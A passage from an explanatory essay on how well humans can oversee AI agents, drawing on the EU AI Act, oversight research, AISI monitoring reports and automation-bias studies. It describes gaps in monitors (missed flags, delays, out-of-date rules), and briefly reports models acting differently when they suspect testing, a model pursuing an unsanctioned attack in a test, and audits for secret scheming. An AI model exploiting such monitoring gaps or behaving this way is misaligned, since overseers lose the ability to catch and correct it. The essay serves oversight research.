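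The amendments also weakened a broader duty in Article 4, which had required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Commission proposed dropping this duty, but lawmakers kept a softer version, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" (quoted by 9am.works), but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The competence requirement for overseers of high-risk systems remains, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

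The payments agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so only the literacy duty would apply to the people who use it. Article 14 also concerns oversight while a system is in use, so it doesn't describe the job of someone who audits a model before release or investigates an incident afterwards.

### What makes oversight effective?

According to a summary by Langer and colleagues, Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that effective overseers need enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. The seminar report adds self-control. The argument is that oversight is meant to reduce risk, and overseers can't do this if they can't learn of a problem or lack the power to act on it. They may also not bother to act if they don't care about the outcome.

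An overseer can lack power even when the facts are available. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes a hazard analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI of a generic AI developer pieced together from companies' public disclosures. One role could approve a model's temporary use before an audit was finished, but the disclosures named nobody who could withdraw that approval. A company may have privately given someone this power, but an outsider can't tell.

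The main weakness of these conditions is that the word "suitable" is vague. If access only means that the log is available, a reviewer who can't understand it still meets the condition. If access includes understanding, the condition is right but doesn't settle how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues could reasonably answer that the amount depends on the risk. The conditions still help decide who is responsible, because Sterz and colleagues consider an overseer effective only if that person is also morally responsible. For example, a company that withholds the logs can't fairly blame the reviewer for missing what was in them.

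Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least understanding of a task that a person must retain to oversee it with AI assistance. They argue that people who receive finished answers get less practice at working out solutions. Nobody notices the loss while the system works well. When something unusual happens, the overseer may no longer be able to work out which assumption failed. More reliable AI doesn't remove the risk, because people get fewer chances to practise when failures are rare.

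The threshold requires three abilities, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another:

- Verification is being able to find unsupported steps and contradictions that fluent writing hides.
- Reconstruction is being able to rebuild the structure of the task under time pressure, including its assumptions and trade-offs, without an automated summary.
- Boundary awareness is recognising when evidence is missing or the uncertainty is too high, and stopping or passing the case on.

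Lin and colleagues want organisations to test these abilities without AI assistance. A software engineer might diagnose a planted bug, and a doctor might review a patient chart with deliberate errors. If overseers can't pass, the organisation should redesign the system, narrow the overseer's role or give the responsibility to someone else.

The paper is inconsistent about how much of the reasoning people must be able to reconstruct. The abstract says the threshold doesn't require all of it, but a later passage requires people to rebuild the reasoning chain when the system fails. The two statements are compatible if people only have to rebuild the main logic of the task. The payments engineer would then have to explain how batch authorisation should work and what would break it, but not which sentence in the agent's trace led to the recommendation. Requiring the engineer to identify that sentence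 too would set a standard that nearly everyone would fail, since people who tried to identify such links in arithmetic traces did little better than guessing.

Even the milder reading doesn't require the overseer to know how the AI system works. Lin and colleagues say that the person who signs off needs knowledge of the field, as distinct from general AI literacy. An engineer could pass every test of payments knowledge and still not know that a second model wrote the summary on the screen. Article 4 has almost the opposite gap, since it promotes knowledge of AI but doesn't mention payments.

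Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of declining gradually. They report no experiment of their own, and a gradual decline seems just as plausible. For example, an engineer might find 70% of planted bugs one year and 60% the next. Their practical proposal doesn't depend on this claim, because a test can have a pass mark even when the ability it measures has no natural cutoff, as driving tests do.

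Ben Green doubts that requiring a human overseer is a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human reviewer when somebody complains. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review this case before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

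The best reply is that weak oversight may be better than none. Suppose an algorithm makes 20 harmful decisions in every 1,000 and the reviewer catches ten. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the reviewer prevents ten harmful decisions. If the agency adopted it only because a reviewer was promised, the policy led to the ten harmful decisions the reviewer missed, and these should be compared with the harm done by the process the algorithm replaced. The disagreement therefore depends partly on what agencies would do without the policy, which a test of reviewers can't show. Green is right to demand evidence in either case, because an agency can't make the comparison without knowing how many errors its reviewer catches.

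### Four jobs with different demands

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK institute AISI, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. Monitoring includes at least two jobs that people may have to do: approving individual actions in advance and reviewing records that software has flagged.

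AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability by how far "we" can tell what a system is doing, but doesn't specify who "we" are. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical monitor as another advanced AI agent. A system can therefore be monitorable by software even if the person who receives the alert doesn't understand it.

The middle three columns of this table are inferences from what each job involves. The last column describes the evidence behind them.

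| Job | What the overseer must understand | Depth | Who is suited to it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving one action | What it will change, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the task permits it | Deep for the action, slight for the model | Someone who knows the affected system | Small studies of people checking agents' work |
| Reviewing flagged records | What normal work looks like, and what the monitor can and can't detect | Moderate, across many cases | Someone who knows the work and has practised with the monitor | Laboratory tasks with far more errors than real work |
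| Auditing a model | What its training rewarded, and what test results predict about real use | Deep for the model | AI and interpretability specialists, with subject experts | Auditing games with planted behaviour |
| Investigating an incident | What happened, in what order, and why | Deep for one case | A team that knows the model, the software and the affected system | Individual investigations |

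Someone approving an action needs to know little about how the model reached it. An engineer who must allow or refuse a change to the payments database should know what the change does and whether a backup exists. However, the engineer usually reads the agent's own explanation of the change first. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis identifies this as a hazard because even skilled reviewers tend to accept the agent's stated intent. It also describes how, as agents write more of a company's code and tests, reviewers gradually come to treat that code as normal, so an agent's blind spots can become part of the standard they use to judge its work. The analysis is based on reasoning about how the parts of such an organisation interact and included no tests of reviewers.

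Reviewers of flagged records have to read many false alarms to find a few real violations. Suppose an agent has 100,000 sessions in a week, of which 20 contain a serious violation. A monitor that flags 80% of those 20 and 0.5% of the rest produces about 516 flags, of which 16 are correct. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag needs 43 hours to read them all. If the reviewer recognises 70% of the flagged violations and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms, about 11 of the 20 violations reach an investigator, along with about 50 false alarms. Knowing more about ordinary work would help the reviewer reject false alarms, but even an expert reviewer can't catch the four violations that the monitor never flagged.

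Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, expect this kind of overload because cybersecurity analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. But the volume varies widely. Help Net Security reports that people at Anthropic read roughly 30 summaries a week from a layered system that monitors its internal coding agents. They have time to study each one, but the oversight depends almost entirely on the earlier layers.

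Reviewers of flags also need to know when the monitor is out of date. According to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, a monitor may keep applying the old model's rules to a new model until somebody updates them. Reviewers must also receive flags in time to act. OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but its reviews arrive about 30 minutes late. By then, someone may already have approved and merged the agent's code, leaving a reviewer who has the facts unable to prevent the harm.

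Auditors have to judge behaviour they haven't seen, so they need to know what a test result predicts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* combines fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. Models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The researchers found this surprising, since one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. An auditor could therefore use such tests to compare models, but not to estimate how often a model will misbehave in real use.

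Knowledge of models isn't enough for auditing either. In the seminar report, Motahhare Eslami describes how ordinary users have found harms that formal audits missed, particularly harms to marginalised groups. An interpretability specialist may not recognise such harms.

Expert auditors can also lack access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its models from inside the company. One was Apollo Research, which was to check whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. Weeks later, Apollo's Alex Meinke complained that OpenAI was limiting the evaluation to part of one model's training. OpenAI's Mark Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run, transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified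 a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Apollo has to check, among other claims, that training gave the models no incentive to secretly work against their developers' intentions. If other stages of training could have created such an incentive, Apollo would need to see those stages too, however expert its staff are.

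An investigator has a known event to explain and, usually, more time. The payments company might discover after release that someone had moved money from an unauthorised account. Investigators would need the original logs, including the subagents' records, and someone who understands authorisation. An AI specialist could rerun the agent many times from just before it skipped the relevant file, to see whether the omission was a fluke. In a real investigation with a similar aim, published in October 2026, AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack during one of its own tests. Such cases show what investigators look for, but not how often they identify the right cause.

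Overseers may also need to know more as models change. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. If a trace no longer contains a stated intention, the reviewer has to recognise from the action itself that it is harmful, which takes more knowledge of the affected system.

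### Do training and mixed teams help?

The seminar report lists training and collaboration among the factors that affect oversight, and describes oversight as spread across several layers and roles. Older automation experiments give some idea of what to expect from training and collaboration. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues compared pairs with people working alone on a simulated flight task. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to follow the automation's wrong instructions and to miss problems it hadn't reported. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but didn't help them notice unreported problems.

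Kathleen Mosier and colleagues followed this up with professional pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001). Two-person crews still made both kinds of error, and neither training nor prompts to verify the automation had any effect. This is discouraging for Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, since people can know about a bias and still have it.

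Practice with actual failures looks more promising. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. An organisation could similarly give its reviewers practice records in which the agent's report contradicts the log, then tell them what they missed. It is uncertain whether this would work for reasoning traces, because a misleading explanation is harder to define than a wrong diagnosis in a simulator.

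The flight experiments also don't test mixed teams, because both members of each pair had similar backgrounds. Naqvi and colleagues' proposal to combine novices and experts is also untested. The argument for mixing is that people with different expertise miss different faults. Suppose half of all faults are mistakes about payments and half are false claims about the agent's own work. A payments engineer catches 80% of the payments faults and 20% of the false claims, and an AI engineer does the reverse. Alone, each catches half of all faults. If they work independently and either can stop a release, two payments engineers together catch 66%, while one engineer of each kind catches 84%.

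False alarms accumulate as well. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound releases, a pair will block 19% of them. Independence is also hard to maintain, since two people who share a decision may each rely on the other to check. Article 14 partly guards against this for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the Act doesn't require them to have different expertise. A fair trial of mixed teams would compare them with pairs who share a background, because in this example adding a second reviewer of either kind catches more faults.
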